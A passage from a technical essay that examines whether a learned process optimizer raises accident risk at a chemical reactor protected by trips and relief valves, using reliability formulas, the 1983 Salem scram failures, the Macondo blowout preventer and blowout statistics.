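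Cheaper improvements may be worth making first. Replacing the single trip's equipment every five years instead of every 20 would reduce the trip's failure probability from 0.029 to 0.014. Better timing of tests also helps a little. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, studied partial tests, which are carried out between full tests and can find only some of the faults. In their example, improving the spacing of the partial tests without changing their number reduced the average failure probability by about 10%.

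### Consequences for the three readings

For the strong reading, the test records only confirm what the accident calculation already assumed, that real layers sometimes fail.

The middle reading is better supported. The measured performance of valves is close to what the reactor's design assumes, and nothing here suggests that trips or relief valves are ten times worse than engineers believe. But if the reactor's yearly test misses 10% of the faults, the single trip and the relief valve together allow about 0.00003 burst vessels a year, three times the target, even if the optimizer causes no extra demands. A defender of the middle reading would need to show that the test misses fewer faults than that, or add the second trip.

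Under the weak reading, the safety system's stated assumptions should include the fault rate, the thoroughness of the test and the trip setting. An owner can check the fault rate from test records, though only slowly. The owner can check the test's thoroughness by comparing the procedure with a list of the ways the equipment can fail, and the trip setting by reviewing the reaction chemistry. None of this requires looking inside the optimizer, but the setting has to suit the temperatures and feed rates at which the optimizer actually runs the reactor.

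## Salem 1983 and Deepwater Horizon 2010, where the last layer failed

Technicians test a trip on a day they choose, when the process is usually calm. Official investigators have documented two emergencies in which the protection failed. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days in 1983. In the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the blowout preventer under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon failed to seal an oil well.

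### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

A reactor like Salem's shuts down when control rods drop into its core and stop the chain reaction. Electric power holds the rods up, and it flows through two circuit breakers. If either one opens, the rods fall.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage attachment and a shunt attachment. The protection system's automatic trip signal operated only the undervoltage attachment, a small latch mechanism whose lever pushed the breaker open when the signal cut its voltage. The manual switch in the control room operated both devices.

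On 22 February 1983, Salem's Unit 1 was running at low power when an electrical fault left the operators unable to control the water supply to the steam generators. The water level fell and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. A supervisor happened to order a manual trip at about the same moment, and the manual signal came 3.6 seconds after the automatic one. The operators did not notice that the automatic trip had failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983) suggested in answers to Senator Joseph Biden that other alarms and a problem with the manual switch had distracted them.

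The plant's staff reviewed the event before restarting. A computer printout gave the time of every signal, and the automatic trip signal came before the manual one, so they concluded that the automatic trip had worked. They could have seen from the printout that the breakers had responded only to the manual signal, but they checked the order of events and not the intervals between them. No procedure explicitly required them to check the timing. They restarted the reactor on 23 February with the automatic trip still not working.

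On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in one steam generator fell too low. Both breakers again stayed shut, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand about 24 seconds later. The next day, after questions from the regulator's inspectors, the staff went back to the first printout and found the earlier failure. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, by a member of the regulator's staff, reports that no American commercial reactor had ever before failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal.

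Neither event damaged the reactor, but the operators would have had much less time to act after a complete loss of feedwater at full power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that in a typical plant of this design they would have had about a minute and a half to trip the reactor before the pressure might deform valves needed for emergency cooling. Tripping the turbine promptly would have kept the pressure well below that level even if the rods never fell.

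### Worn latches

The undervoltage attachments had stuck. In *Salem Restart Status Report*, a paper for the regulator's commissioners, Dircks (1983) gave wear from frequent use as the most probable cause and said that poor lubrication would have made it worse. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

Salem had warnings before the failure. At Unit 2, one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed during a real trip in January 1983. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the breaker attachments at Unit 1, but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The work order described the job as not safety-related, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed it.

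On 20 February both breakers worked during real trips, but two days later both failed. In the simple formula for hidden faults, a trip works until a fault appears at a random moment. At 0.02 faults a year, the rate assumed for the chemical reactor's trip, the chance of a new fault in any two days is about one in 9,000, so the formula is hard to reconcile with the failures at Salem. The Salem latches were probably marginal, with enough friction to stick sometimes. One successful operation is weak evidence that a device in that condition will work the next time. The regulator's consultants, reviewing the plant's new test procedure, said that a single failure in a series of trips indicates a severe problem, however many successes follow it.

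The plant did test the breakers. Technicians tripped each one through its undervoltage attachment every two months and operated it through the shunt attachment every week. The weekly exercise did not check the undervoltage attachment, which the automatic signal relied on. It may even have damaged the latches, since Dircks lists vibration from repeated operation of the breaker as one possible cause.

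### The regulator's response

The commission proposed a penalty of $850,000 and set up a task force on what the failures meant for other plants. The task force published its findings as NUREG-1000, and in July 1983 the commission sent its requirements to every reactor operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* summarizes them in four groups:

- Operators had to analyze every unplanned shutdown before restarting, and to have equipment that recorded enough data for them to do it.
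- They had to classify every component needed for a trip as safety-related, and keep the manufacturer's instructions up to date.
- After maintenance, they had to test that the equipment could do its safety job before returning it to service.
- They had to improve the trip system itself. In reactors by Westinghouse, which built Salem's, the automatic signal now had to operate the shunt attachment too.

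This list gives some support to the case for independent protection, since the commission responded to poor protection by demanding improvements to it, and none of the four groups concerns the ordinary control system. But Salem's breakers failed even though the commission had already sent plants two bulletins and a circular about closely related breaker problems, in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

The task force also wanted Westinghouse reactors to have a second, different shutdown system. According to meeting minutes published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a reviewer, W. Kerr, asked how this matched the problem, since the task force itself had blamed poor maintenance and poor management. The same question applies to the chemical reactor. A second trip with another manufacturer's valve would not share the first one's design faults, but the same technicians would maintain both.

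### The blowout preventer at the Macondo well

In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing work on the Macondo well. Its blowout preventer, a stack of valves, stood on the seabed about 1,500 meters below. *Blowout Preventer System* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) describes the stack as 57 feet tall and weighing about 400 tons. Some of its elements seal the gap around the drill pipe. The blind shear ram is designed for emergencies and has two blades to cut through the pipe and then seal the whole well.

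The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives the fullest account of why the last layer failed on Deepwater Horizon, drawing on tests that most earlier investigators had not seen. On the evening of 20 April, the crew was replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. They had misread a pressure test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. According to the board's simulation, oil and gas began to flow into the well at about 8:51 p.m.

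| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| about 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes a rubber seal around the pipe, but it leaks |
| about 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes a pipe ram, a stronger seal, and the flow from the well stops |
| about 9:49 p.m. | Gas that had already passed the preventer explodes on the rig |
| 9:52 to 9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect button, with no sign of any effect |

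The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17. It probably also cut the power, communication and hydraulic lines to the seabed. Losing all three should have triggered the deadman, an automatic system that closes the blind shear ram.

The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either could do the job alone. The blue pod didn't work because faulty wiring had drained its main battery before the accident. In the yellow pod, a critical valve had two coils, and either was supposed to open it, but they were wired to pull against each other. When investigators tested the valve, it always opened with one coil powered, but with both powered it stayed shut in all but one test.

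According to the board, a second fault in the yellow pod happened to cancel the first. One of the pod's small batteries had run down, so only one coil received the command. With nothing opposing it, that coil opened the valve and the shear ram began to close.

No regulation or recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, routinely inspected the preventer and ran weekly tests of the parts used in daily drilling, but these checks could not reveal faults in the emergency system. The manufacturer's acceptance test would have detected the wiring faults in both pods.

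### How the emergency helped to defeat the device

The shear ram still did not seal the well, because the pipe had bent to one side and part of it lay outside the blades. The ram punctured the pipe instead of cutting through it, and the well began to flow again minutes after the pipe ram had stopped it.

The board thinks well pressure most likely bent the pipe. When the pipe ram closed, it sealed the space around the pipe but not the pipe itself. The well's full pressure therefore built up inside the pipe, while the pressure outside it, above the ram, kept falling as fluid escaped onto the rig. No pipe is perfectly straight. On a slight curve, the outer wall is longer than the inner one, so internal pressure pushes harder on the outer wall and bends the pipe further. The pipe buckles once the pressure difference is large enough. Engineers knew about this effect in pipelines and well casings,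 but earlier investigators had not applied it to the Macondo drill pipe.

The board considered other explanations, including the weight of pipe dropping from the burning rig and the drag of fluid rushing up the well, and cannot rule all of them out. Some earlier investigators doubted that the deadman worked that night. If it didn't, the ram closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it. But on each of these accounts, the forces that bent the pipe came from the blowout or from the attempt to stop it.

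The emergency also affected other parts of the preventer. The first rubber seal leaked, probably because the fast-moving flow had eroded it. If the seal had held, the pressure inside the preventer would probably have been too high for the shear ram to cut even a centered pipe.

At Macondo, the failure of the last safety layer was not independent of the event that created the need for it, as the accident calculation assumes. High pressure in the well made the shear ram necessary and probably also moved the pipe out of its reach, which required no shared sensor or wire.

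The chemical reactor has a similar connection. The optimizer cannot send a signal to the relief valve, but the valve has to vent whatever is in the vessel. If a violent runaway threw sticky foam into the valve's inlet, the valve could fail in the kind of runaway it was installed to handle, even after passing every bench test. A failure probability of 0.01 would then be accurate for mild demands but too low for a violent runaway.

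### What happened in other blowouts

In one published count, blowout preventers appear to have done badly in real emergencies. Midé Technology Corporation's *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010), written for the American offshore regulator, checked a study of blowouts between 1980 and 2007 off eastern Canada, Britain, Norway and the American Gulf coast. The risk consultancy DNV had finished that study six weeks before the Macondo blowout. In the 11 blowouts that came from deep underground in more than 100 meters of water, the preventer secured the well six times and failed five times. Yet fault trees, which calculate a failure probability from the failure rates of components, gave a preventer with one blind shear ram a reliability of 99%.

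If these eleven cases were a fair sample of emergencies, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from 17% to 77% (at 95% confidence) because the sample is so small, but even the low end of that range is far above 1%.

But they are not a fair sample. When Midé Technology Corporation searched the underlying database itself, it found ten such incidents.

| Date | What happened | Did the preventer fail? |
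| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1984 | The shear ram lacked the power to cut the pipe, and the backup control failed | Yes |
| September 1984 | An explosion had cut the hydraulic lines | Yes |
| 1985 | The crew eventually closed the well with the preventer | No |
| 1988 | The crew had already removed the preventer | No |
| 1989 | Gas came up around the casing, and the crew diverted it | No |
| 1996 | The rams closed, but the flow did not change | Yes |
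| 1997 | The preventer closed, but gas was already above it | Yes |
| 1999 | The crew did not use the preventer | No |
| 2000 | A worker drilling holes in a control panel hit the disconnect button | Probably |
| 2002 | The crew did not use the preventer | No |

Only the 1985 entry clearly describes a preventer closing a well. In three of the other four "No" entries, the crew had removed the preventer or did not use it. So the table contains very few real successes, as one would expect from a list of blowouts, since there is usually no blowout when a preventer closes in time.

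The "Yes" entries are more informative. In September 1984, the explosion disabled the blowout preventer that was supposed to limit the damage, so Macondo was not the first accident in which the emergency helped disable the preventer.

### The missing successes

To turn five failures into a failure rate, we need to know how many times a preventer had to act. Drillers call an unwanted flow into the well a kick, and most kicks end without an accident. Five failures would be a rate of 1%, as the fault trees predicted, if there were 500 serious kicks in deep water during those 28 years, but 10% if there were only 50.

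Holland and Skalle, in *Deepwater Kicks and BOP Performance*, found 48 kicks in a set of deepwater wells, mainly by reading daily drilling reports. A later study, *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks*, used reports to the regulator on 259 wells. Neither study gives a total for four regions over 28 years, but they show that someone could compile one.

Even a complete count could mislead, because kicks vary so much in severity. As an invented example, suppose crews caught 490 of 500 kicks early, when the flow was weak, and the preventer worked every time. In the other ten, the well was already flowing hard, and the preventer failed in five. The preventer would then be 99% reliable overall but 50% reliable in the worst emergencies. The fault trees and the blowout record might therefore both be roughly right.

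The public figures for refineries and chemical plants have a similar gap. *Recommended Practice 754*, published by API, the American oil industry's trade association, sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The first two cover releases of material, and API collects them in an industry survey. Demands on safety systems, such as a trip that acts or a relief valve that opens, mostly belong in Tier 3, which API intends for internal use at each plant. Outsiders can therefore count many of the releases but not the times when protection worked and nothing escaped. A company that pooled its Tier 3 records could calculate a failure rate per demand, and publishing it would help to settle this part of the argument.

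Nuclear regulators were better placed to estimate failure rates because reactors tripped often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had been assuming three failures in 100,000 trip demands, and they said that counting Salem would roughly double that rate. The commission's calculations used about ten demands a year per reactor, so the doubled rate would mean one failure per reactor in about 1,700 years, but Salem had two in four days. The staff acknowledged that plants might differ far more than the calculations implied, partly because of maintenance.

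### What carries over to a learned optimizer

Neither accident involved a learned optimizer. At Salem, an electrical fault led to the first demand on the safety system, and ordinary low-power operation led to the second. The demand at Macondo followed a crew's misjudgment. The two cases therefore cannot show whether a learned optimizer would cause more demands than people and conventional controls do.

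The two accidents do refute the strong reading. The worst-case-controller argument holds only if the trip acts whenever the process passes its limit, and at Salem it did not. The protection must also bring the process back once it acts, and at Macondo the shear ram closed without sealing the well. Both devices were badly maintained or badly tested, so a defender can limit the claim to plants with good protection, but then someone has to check that a given plant has it.

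The middle reading's best defense is to disconnect the optimizer after the first trip it causes. These cases matter more as a warning about that defense than as statistics. At Salem, trained staff mistook a failed trip for a successful one, even though they had a timed record of it. Recognizing an optimizer's part in a trip would probably be harder.

The mistake would also make an accident more likely. Suppose the chemical reactor's trip sticks during a demand, an operator cuts the feed by hand at the same moment, and everyone assumes that the trip worked. The demand could have revealed the fault, but nobody looked closely enough to see it. If the optimizer goes back into service and causes another demand before the next yearly test, only the relief valve is left, and the chance of a burst vessel in that demand is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

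Macondo instead shows that, as in the cold reactor example, the state of the process when a demand comes can decide whether the protection works. Two optimizers could each cause one demand in ten years but leave the trip and the relief valve with very different conditions to handle, and counting trips would not reveal that difference.

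## How the accident rate changes when trips are needed more often

The usual multiplication of the layers would overestimate the accident rate if an optimizer raised demands from the 0.1 a year assumed in the reactor's design to 10. It would predict 100 times as many burst vessels, but a demand that occurs when the trip has failed also exposes the fault, and technicians can repair it before the next demand. The accident rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which the trip develops faults. Defenders of the irrelevance claim would expect such a limit, but for this reactor it is 20 times the target.

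### Demands that find a failed trip

Let L be the rate at which hidden faults appear in the trip system, T the time between proof tests, and D the demand rate. The calculation covers one trip system between consecutive proof tests.

1. The trip starts in working order. As long as LT is small, the chance that a fault appears in any short period dt is close to L dt.
2. A fault that appears at time t stays hidden until the test at time T, unless a demand comes first. If demands arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the remaining time is 1 − exp(−D(T − t)).
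3. The first such demand gets past the trip and reaches the relief valve. The staff now know about the fault, so they keep the reactor shut down until they have repaired it.

Adding up over every moment at which the fault could appear gives the expected number of these events between two tests:

∫₀ᵀ L[1 − exp(−D(T − t))] dt = L[T − (1 − exp(−DT))/D]

Dividing by T gives h, the yearly rate at which demands meet a failed trip:

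h = L[1 − (1 − exp(−DT))/(DT)]

When demands are rare, DT is small and exp(−DT) is close to 1 − DT + (DT)²/2. The formula then reduces to DLT/2, which is the demand rate times the trip's average probability of failure on demand. When demands are frequent, the fraction inside the brackets shrinks toward zero and h approaches L, because a demand follows nearly every fault before the next test.

For the reactor, L is 0.02 a year and T is one year. The relief valve fails one time in 100, so the vessel bursts at a rate of 0.01 × h.

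| Demands a year | Demands that meet a failed trip, per year | Burst vessels a year | Simple multiplication would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00097 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Ceiling | 0.02 | 0.0002 | none |

The relief valve faces at most one demand every 50 years on average, however badly the optimizer behaves, so its own figure of 0.01 still applies.

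Reliability engineers have known for decades that simple multiplication becomes inaccurate when demands are frequent relative to tests. Rushton, in *The Selection of Trip System Configuration*, notes that it is valid only if the demand rate times the test interval is far below one, and refers readers to a 1982 paper by F. P. Lees for the general case. At one demand a year and one test a year, the product is one, so the condition is not met. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, argue that the usual division into low and high demand is hard to justify, and show that a single model can cover every demand rate.

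Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, reproduces the integral that Jin and colleagues used, which gives the formula for h when LT is small. Tveit objects to their description of the integral, which suggests that only the first demand after a test counts. If that were so, the accident rate would eventually fall as demands became more frequent, because the first demand would nearly always come before any fault. The integral is still correct, because demands in a real plant continue after the first one.

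Tveit also simulated a single trip, which provides a check on the formula. With an average of 0.1, 1 and 10 demands between tests, the simulated accident rates were 0.0465, 0.356 and 0.890 times the fault rate, while the formula gives 0.048, 0.368 and 0.900. The results differ slightly, mainly because Tveit's trip fails much more often between tests than the reactor's does.

### What the ceiling is worth

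The ceiling of 0.0002 burst vessels a year equals one burst every 5,000 years. If the owner's target allowed that rate, the middle reading would hold however much the optimizer increased demands, but it does not with a target of one burst every 100,000 years.

Most of the proportional increase in the accident rate happens well before the rate reaches its ceiling. Going from 0.1 demands a year to 1 makes accidents nearly eight times as frequent, while going from 1 to 10 multiplies them by only about two and a half. This is unfortunate because the owner might dismiss one trip a year as bad luck, whereas ten would interrupt production so much that the owner would surely investigate.

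Proof tests lose their value as demands become more frequent, because T drops out of the formula. In the earlier case, a yearly test misses 10% of the faults and the equipment is replaced every 20 years. At the design rate of 0.1 demands a year, the vessel bursts about 0.00002 times a year, twice the target. Simple multiplication gives 0.00003 because it ignores that demands find some of these faults. At 10 demands a year, the imperfect test makes almost no difference because demands find the faults first, but each time one does, the relief valve has to prevent the burst.

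To stay below the ceiling, technicians have to test the trip more often than demands occur. To meet its target, the reactor would need a test about every 38 days at one demand a year, and every four days at ten demands a year.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, reach a similar result for a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. A trip opens the outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device opens it if the trip fails. Using simple multiplication and a target of one accident in 10,000 years, they find that the trip needs 3.6 tests a year if there are 2 demands a year, and 36 tests a year if there are 20. Allowing for the faults that demands reveal would reduce the 36 tests only to about 29. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic and expect it would wear out the equipment.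 They recommend counting successful responses to demands as part of the test program, and want the industry to agree on how to do this.

When demands are frequent, IEC 61511 allows the hourly failure measure, which does not depend on the demand rate. Using this measure amounts to designing for the ceiling on the accident rate, so the standard does not support the irrelevance claim. The reactor's trip fails 0.02 times a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only safety integrity level 1. To lower the ceiling to the target, the owner would need a trip that failed 0.001 times a year.

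An optimizer could also make an existing trip violate the standard. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, a level 2 trip may use single components if it faces no more than one demand a year. Above that rate, it has to keep working after any one component fails. If the owner had rated the reactor's trip at level 2, an optimizer that caused two demands a year would force the owner to install backup components.

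### Designing for the ceiling

A second trip lowers the ceiling considerably. If 10% of trip failures disable both trips, these shared failures occur 0.002 times a year, and the ceiling falls to about 0.00002 burst vessels a year, which is still twice the target. If the second trip is different enough from the first that only 5% of failures are shared, the ceiling falls to roughly the target.

Separate faults that happen to overlap add little to this. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated two trips without shared failures and found that the accident rate can rise with the demand rate, peak and then fall. It falls when demands come often enough to reveal a fault in one trip before the other fails too. At still higher demand rates, repair time becomes the main problem.

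This benefit depends on someone checking both trips after every demand. If either trip can stop the reactor, a successful shutdown does not show that both worked. In *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011) give the example of three gas detectors, any two of which can raise the alarm. After a successful alarm, someone has to check whether the third detector also worked. Jin and colleagues also warn that engineers should be much more cautious about counting real emergencies as tests than about counting routine operation of the same equipment.

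This is the strongest version of the middle reading so far. An owner who installs two sufficiently different trips can limit the damage from extra demands without knowing how many the optimizer will cause. This requires more protection than the reactor has, and it depends on a few further assumptions about how demands affect the equipment.

### What removes the ceiling

The formula for h assumes that a demand only reveals faults. If a demand can also cause the trip to fail, the ceiling disappears. Suppose each demand has a chance q of defeating a trip that was in working order. The rate becomes

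h = L[1 − (1 − exp(−DT))/(DT)] + qD

and the last term grows without limit. With q = 0.001, it adds 0.00001 × D burst vessels a year. At the design rate of 0.1 demands a year, the extra risk is a tenth of the target, which nobody would notice in such a rough calculation. At one demand a year it equals the whole target. At 20 it equals the old ceiling, and at 100 it is five times the old ceiling.

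The value of 0.001 is only an illustration, but the mechanism is real. At Macondo, the blowout probably bent the pipe out of the shear ram's reach. Rushton mentions that this kind of calculation becomes more complicated when the same cause creates the demand and makes the trip fail. In a reactor, a fast runaway could block the trip's pressure line with foam or polymer.

A trip can also fail partway through its response. *Reliability Modelling of Redundant Safety Systems without Automatic Diagnostics*, by Alizadeh and Sriramula, includes this possibility in a model of a relief valve, where the risk depends on how long each demand lasts. If a valve has to stay open for an hour, the chance of an ordinary random fault during that hour would be about 0.000002 at the trip's rate of 0.02 faults a year. A value of q as high as 0.001 would therefore have to come from the stress of the emergency.

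Wear has a similar effect. *A two-scale maintenance policy for protection systems subject to shocks* models each demand as a shock that may raise the protection system's failure rate. Dircks considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause of the Salem failures. If a demand damages the trip but the trip still works that time, a proof test may find the damage before the next demand. But when demands are much more frequent than tests, the next demand will usually come before a test, and the extra term is again close to qD.

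Proof tests provide little information about q, because technicians carry them out when the process is calm. An owner could estimate q from records of real demands, but showing with 95% confidence that q is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 demands without such a failure. At 0.1 demands a year, that is 30,000 years of operation for one reactor.

The ceiling also depends on how people respond to a failed trip. If they keep the reactor running during repairs, each further demand goes straight to the relief valve. If repairs take two days, this adds about 0.00011 × D to h, which is small at ten demands a year but also grows without limit as D increases. Tveit considers it unrealistic to keep running with a single trip out of service, though this is more common when a second trip remains available.

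The staff also have to recognize that the trip failed. If the relief valve opens and they conclude that it opened too early, the trip stays faulty. Missing half of these failures would double the ceiling on the accident rate. If the staff missed all of them until the next proof test, the rate would again rise in proportion to the number of demands, reaching 0.001 burst vessels a year at ten demands a year.

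Even a successful trip involves some risk, because operators then have to restart the plant, and Rushton notes that shutting down and starting up are generally more hazardous than steady operation. If one restart in 100,000 led to an accident of similar severity that the protection could not stop, ten trips a year would add 0.0001 accidents a year. This risk is also proportional to D, and a more reliable trip would not reduce it.

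### One optimizer and many trips

So far the optimizer has controlled one reactor with one trip for runaway. A plant-wide optimizer can change conditions in many vessels, and the accident rates add up:

F = h₁p₁ + h₂p₂ + h₃p₃ + …

Here each h is the rate at which demands occur while a given trip is failed, and each p is the chance that the relief valve behind that trip also fails.

For ten reactors like this one, the design figure is 0.0001 burst vessels a year across the site, or one in 10,000 years. If the optimizer raises the demand rate to one demand a year on each reactor, the total is 0.0007, or one in about 1,400 years. At the ceiling, the total is 0.002, or one in 500 years. Each reactor has a ceiling, but the total grows with the number of reactors the optimizer can affect.

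Adding the rates is correct even if the demands are not independent, because expected numbers add whether or not the events happen together. But timing matters because disconnecting the optimizer after it causes one trip limits the damage only if the trips come one at a time. If a faulty version pushes all ten reactors toward their limits in the same hour, all ten trips might have to act before anyone disconnects it. The chance of a burst vessel is then about 0.001 instead of 0.0001.

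Rushton notes that in plants where several processes share heat and materials, one shutdown can cause others. For example, if the reactor's coolant also absorbs heat from a neighboring unit, stopping the reactor could upset that unit. An analyst who counts only the demands that the optimizer causes directly will then underestimate its effect.

### Better control and smaller margins

None of this shows that an optimizer would raise the demand rate. An optimizer could just as well lower it, because a controller that holds the temperature steady should bring the reactor to its trip setting less often. According to Imubit, small, repeated swings in temperature or pressure are harmless by themselves, but they make it more likely that a sticking valve or a change in the cooling water will cause a trip. Operators compensate by running the process well away from the limit, which protects against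 trips but doesn't make the swings smaller.

But a steadier reactor can also run closer to its limit without tripping more often, so the optimizer's owner can choose between fewer demands on the safety system and more output.

Rice's formula, a result from the theory of random noise, shows how much is at stake. It gives the average rate at which a randomly varying quantity rises through a limit:

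crossings per year = ν₀ exp(−m²/2)

Here m is the distance from the average to the limit in standard deviations, and ν₀ is the characteristic frequency, the number of times a year that the quantity rises through its average. The formula assumes that the variation follows a bell curve and that its pattern doesn't change over time.

With ν₀ fixed, reducing m by one standard deviation, from 4 to 3, multiplies the crossings by exp(3.5), or about 33.

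For the reactor, the trip's pressure setting corresponds to about 88 °C. Suppose the temperature averages 80 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so that m is 4. A demand rate of 0.1 a year then implies that ν₀ is about 300 a year, which means the temperature swings slowly, a little less than once a day. Suppose also that the optimizer reduces the standard deviation to 1.6 °C and the high-pressure alarm corresponds to 86 °C.

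| Average temperature | Standard deviation | Margin to the trip (m) | Alarms a year | Demands a year | Burst vessels a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 °C, before the optimizer | 2.0 °C | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 80 °C | 1.6 °C | 5 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 81.6 °C | 1.6 °C | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 83.2 °C | 1.6 °C | 3 | 64 | 3.3 | 0.00014 |

If the owner keeps the average temperature the same, the optimizer reduces demands on the trip by a factor of about 90. If the owner raises it by 1.6 °C, the reaction runs about 12% faster, but the reactor is only as safe as it was in the original design. Raising it another 1.6 °C makes the vessel burst about 15 times as often as in the original design. Accidents increase by a smaller factor than demands because the accident rate is approaching its upper limit.

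In this example, a 3.2 °C difference in setpoint separates a large improvement in safety from a serious deterioration. Control quality is the same in the last three rows. We can therefore infer little about an optimizer's effect on safety from how steadily it runs the plant unless we also know the setpoint.

### Limits of the margin calculation

The calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of better control, because some demands come from sudden equipment failures, such as a broken coolant pump, that can trip the reactor however steady it was beforehand. Suppose these failures account for half of the original 0.1 demands a year. An optimizer that increased m from 4 to 5 would then reduce demands only to about 0.05 a year, but one that reduced m to 3 would still raise them to about 1.7.

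This asymmetry probably holds in many plants, because good control can remove only the demands that poor control was causing, while a lost margin can add far more demands than there were originally.

Real variation may not follow a bell curve either. If large swings are more common than the curve predicts, losing one standard deviation of margin will usually raise the demand rate by less than a factor of 33, and gaining one will lower it by less. The optimizer could also change ν₀ by moving the setpoints more often. This has a smaller effect, because the number of crossings is only proportional to ν₀. Twice as many swings of the same size would double the number of demands, as would losing about 0.2 standard deviations of margin.

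An owner can keep some of the margin. Imubit says sites typically configure fixed operating limits for its optimizer. In the example, an upper limit of 80 °C on the setpoint would preserve the whole safety gain, and a limit of 81.6 °C would keep demands at their old rate. To choose between them, the owner has to study the optimizer's behavior at least enough to estimate how much the temperature varies under its control.

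### What plant records can show

The evidence from companies that make or use these optimizers does not settle whether trips are needed more or less often after installation. Imubit reports a reduction but gives no counts, and the four-year record at ENEOS Materials is too short to tell. The example suggesting an increase, in which a crude-oil unit loses its safety margin to a controller, is hypothetical. None of this can replace an independent count of trips before and after installation.

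Adding up the demands on different trips makes such a count more practical. If one optimizer can reach 20 similar trips, five years of records before its installation and five years after give 100 trip-years for each period. At 0.1 demands per trip per year, the owner would expect 10 demands in the first period. If the optimizer tripled the rate, there would be about 30 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A 33-fold increase would be obvious within a few months.

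A benefit would be harder to prove. If the optimizer halved the demand rate, the count would fall from about 10 to 5, which could easily be chance. Several plants would have to pool their records to show an improvement of that size. The demands would also have to be fairly independent, since ten reactors tripping on the same bad afternoon could dominate the comparison. An analyst should count such a cluster as ten demands when estimating the accident rate, but as one event when judging whether the optimizer caused a change.

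Alarms give earlier evidence because they are more frequent than trips. In the last row of the margin table, they rise from 3 a year to 64, so an operator would notice within weeks and could act before the first extra trip. However, alarms also double in the third row, where the demand rate hasn't changed. The alarm threshold is closer to the average temperature than the trip setting is, so a small shift in the average affects alarms and trips differently.

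The standard deviation alone would mislead the owner, because it improves by the same amount in all three rows with the optimizer. Imubit recommends tracking it together with alarms and demand counts. The distance between the average and the trip setting belongs on that list too, and a plant can calculate it from temperature records it already keeps. Tracking this distance would reveal a shrinking margin before the trips did, but only for the kinds of accident that bring the process to a trip setting.

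## Hazards that trips and relief valves do not cover

Tracking the reactor's distance from its trip setting helps only with accidents that bring the process to that setting. In some accident sequences the process never reaches it, and in others it does so in a state that the trip and the relief valve cannot handle. Even a small share of these uncovered sequences can outweigh everything in the calculation so far.

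### A gap of one in 1,000

Let D be the number of dangerous deviations a year, meaning events in which the process starts toward an accident. Let u be the share of them that no layer can stop, and p₁ and p₂ the failure probabilities of the trip and the relief valve. The accident rate is

f = D(1 − u)p₁p₂ + Du

The reactor has 0.1 dangerous deviations a year, and each layer fails one time in 100. If one deviation in 1,000 is uncovered, the first term, for covered deviations, is still 0.00001 a year. The second term, for uncovered deviations, is 0.0001 a year, which alone is ten times the target.

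| Change to the reactor | Covered accidents a year | Uncovered accidents a year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Second trip, with 10% of failures shared | 0.0000011 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| A trip that never fails | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Half as many dangerous deviations | 0.000005 | 0.00005 | 0.000055 |

A perfect trip would make the reactor only about 9% safer, while halving the number of deviations would make it twice as safe. The optimizer's behavior matters most in sequences that trips and relief valves do not cover, because good control is the reactor's only protection against them.

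The rate of uncovered accidents also keeps rising as deviations become more frequent. The rate of covered accidents levels off because frequent demands reveal hidden faults in the safety equipment, but uncovered accidents happen even when the equipment has no fault. At ten deviations a year, the reactor would have 0.01 uncovered accidents a year, or one in 100 years, compared with about 0.00018 covered accidents a year.

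A gap in the trip alone does much less harm. If one deviation in 1,000 gets past the trip but not the relief valve, that adds 0.000001 burst vessels a year. This kind of gap would use up the whole target only if it let one deviation in 100 past the trip.

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and no owner could replace it with a measured one. The layers have to cover all but one deviation in 10,000 just to keep the uncovered term from exceeding the target, and the reactor has one deviation every ten years, which is too few to measure so small a fraction. Engineers therefore have to argue that they have thought of every sequence that matters. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has described several plants where engineers had missed one.

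### T2 Laboratories, 2007

T2 Laboratories made a gasoline additive in a 9,300-liter reactor in Jacksonville, Florida. According to the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the reactor burst on 19 December 2007, during the company's 175th batch, with the force of about 640 kg of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including one of the two owners, and injured 32 people, most of them at neighboring businesses.

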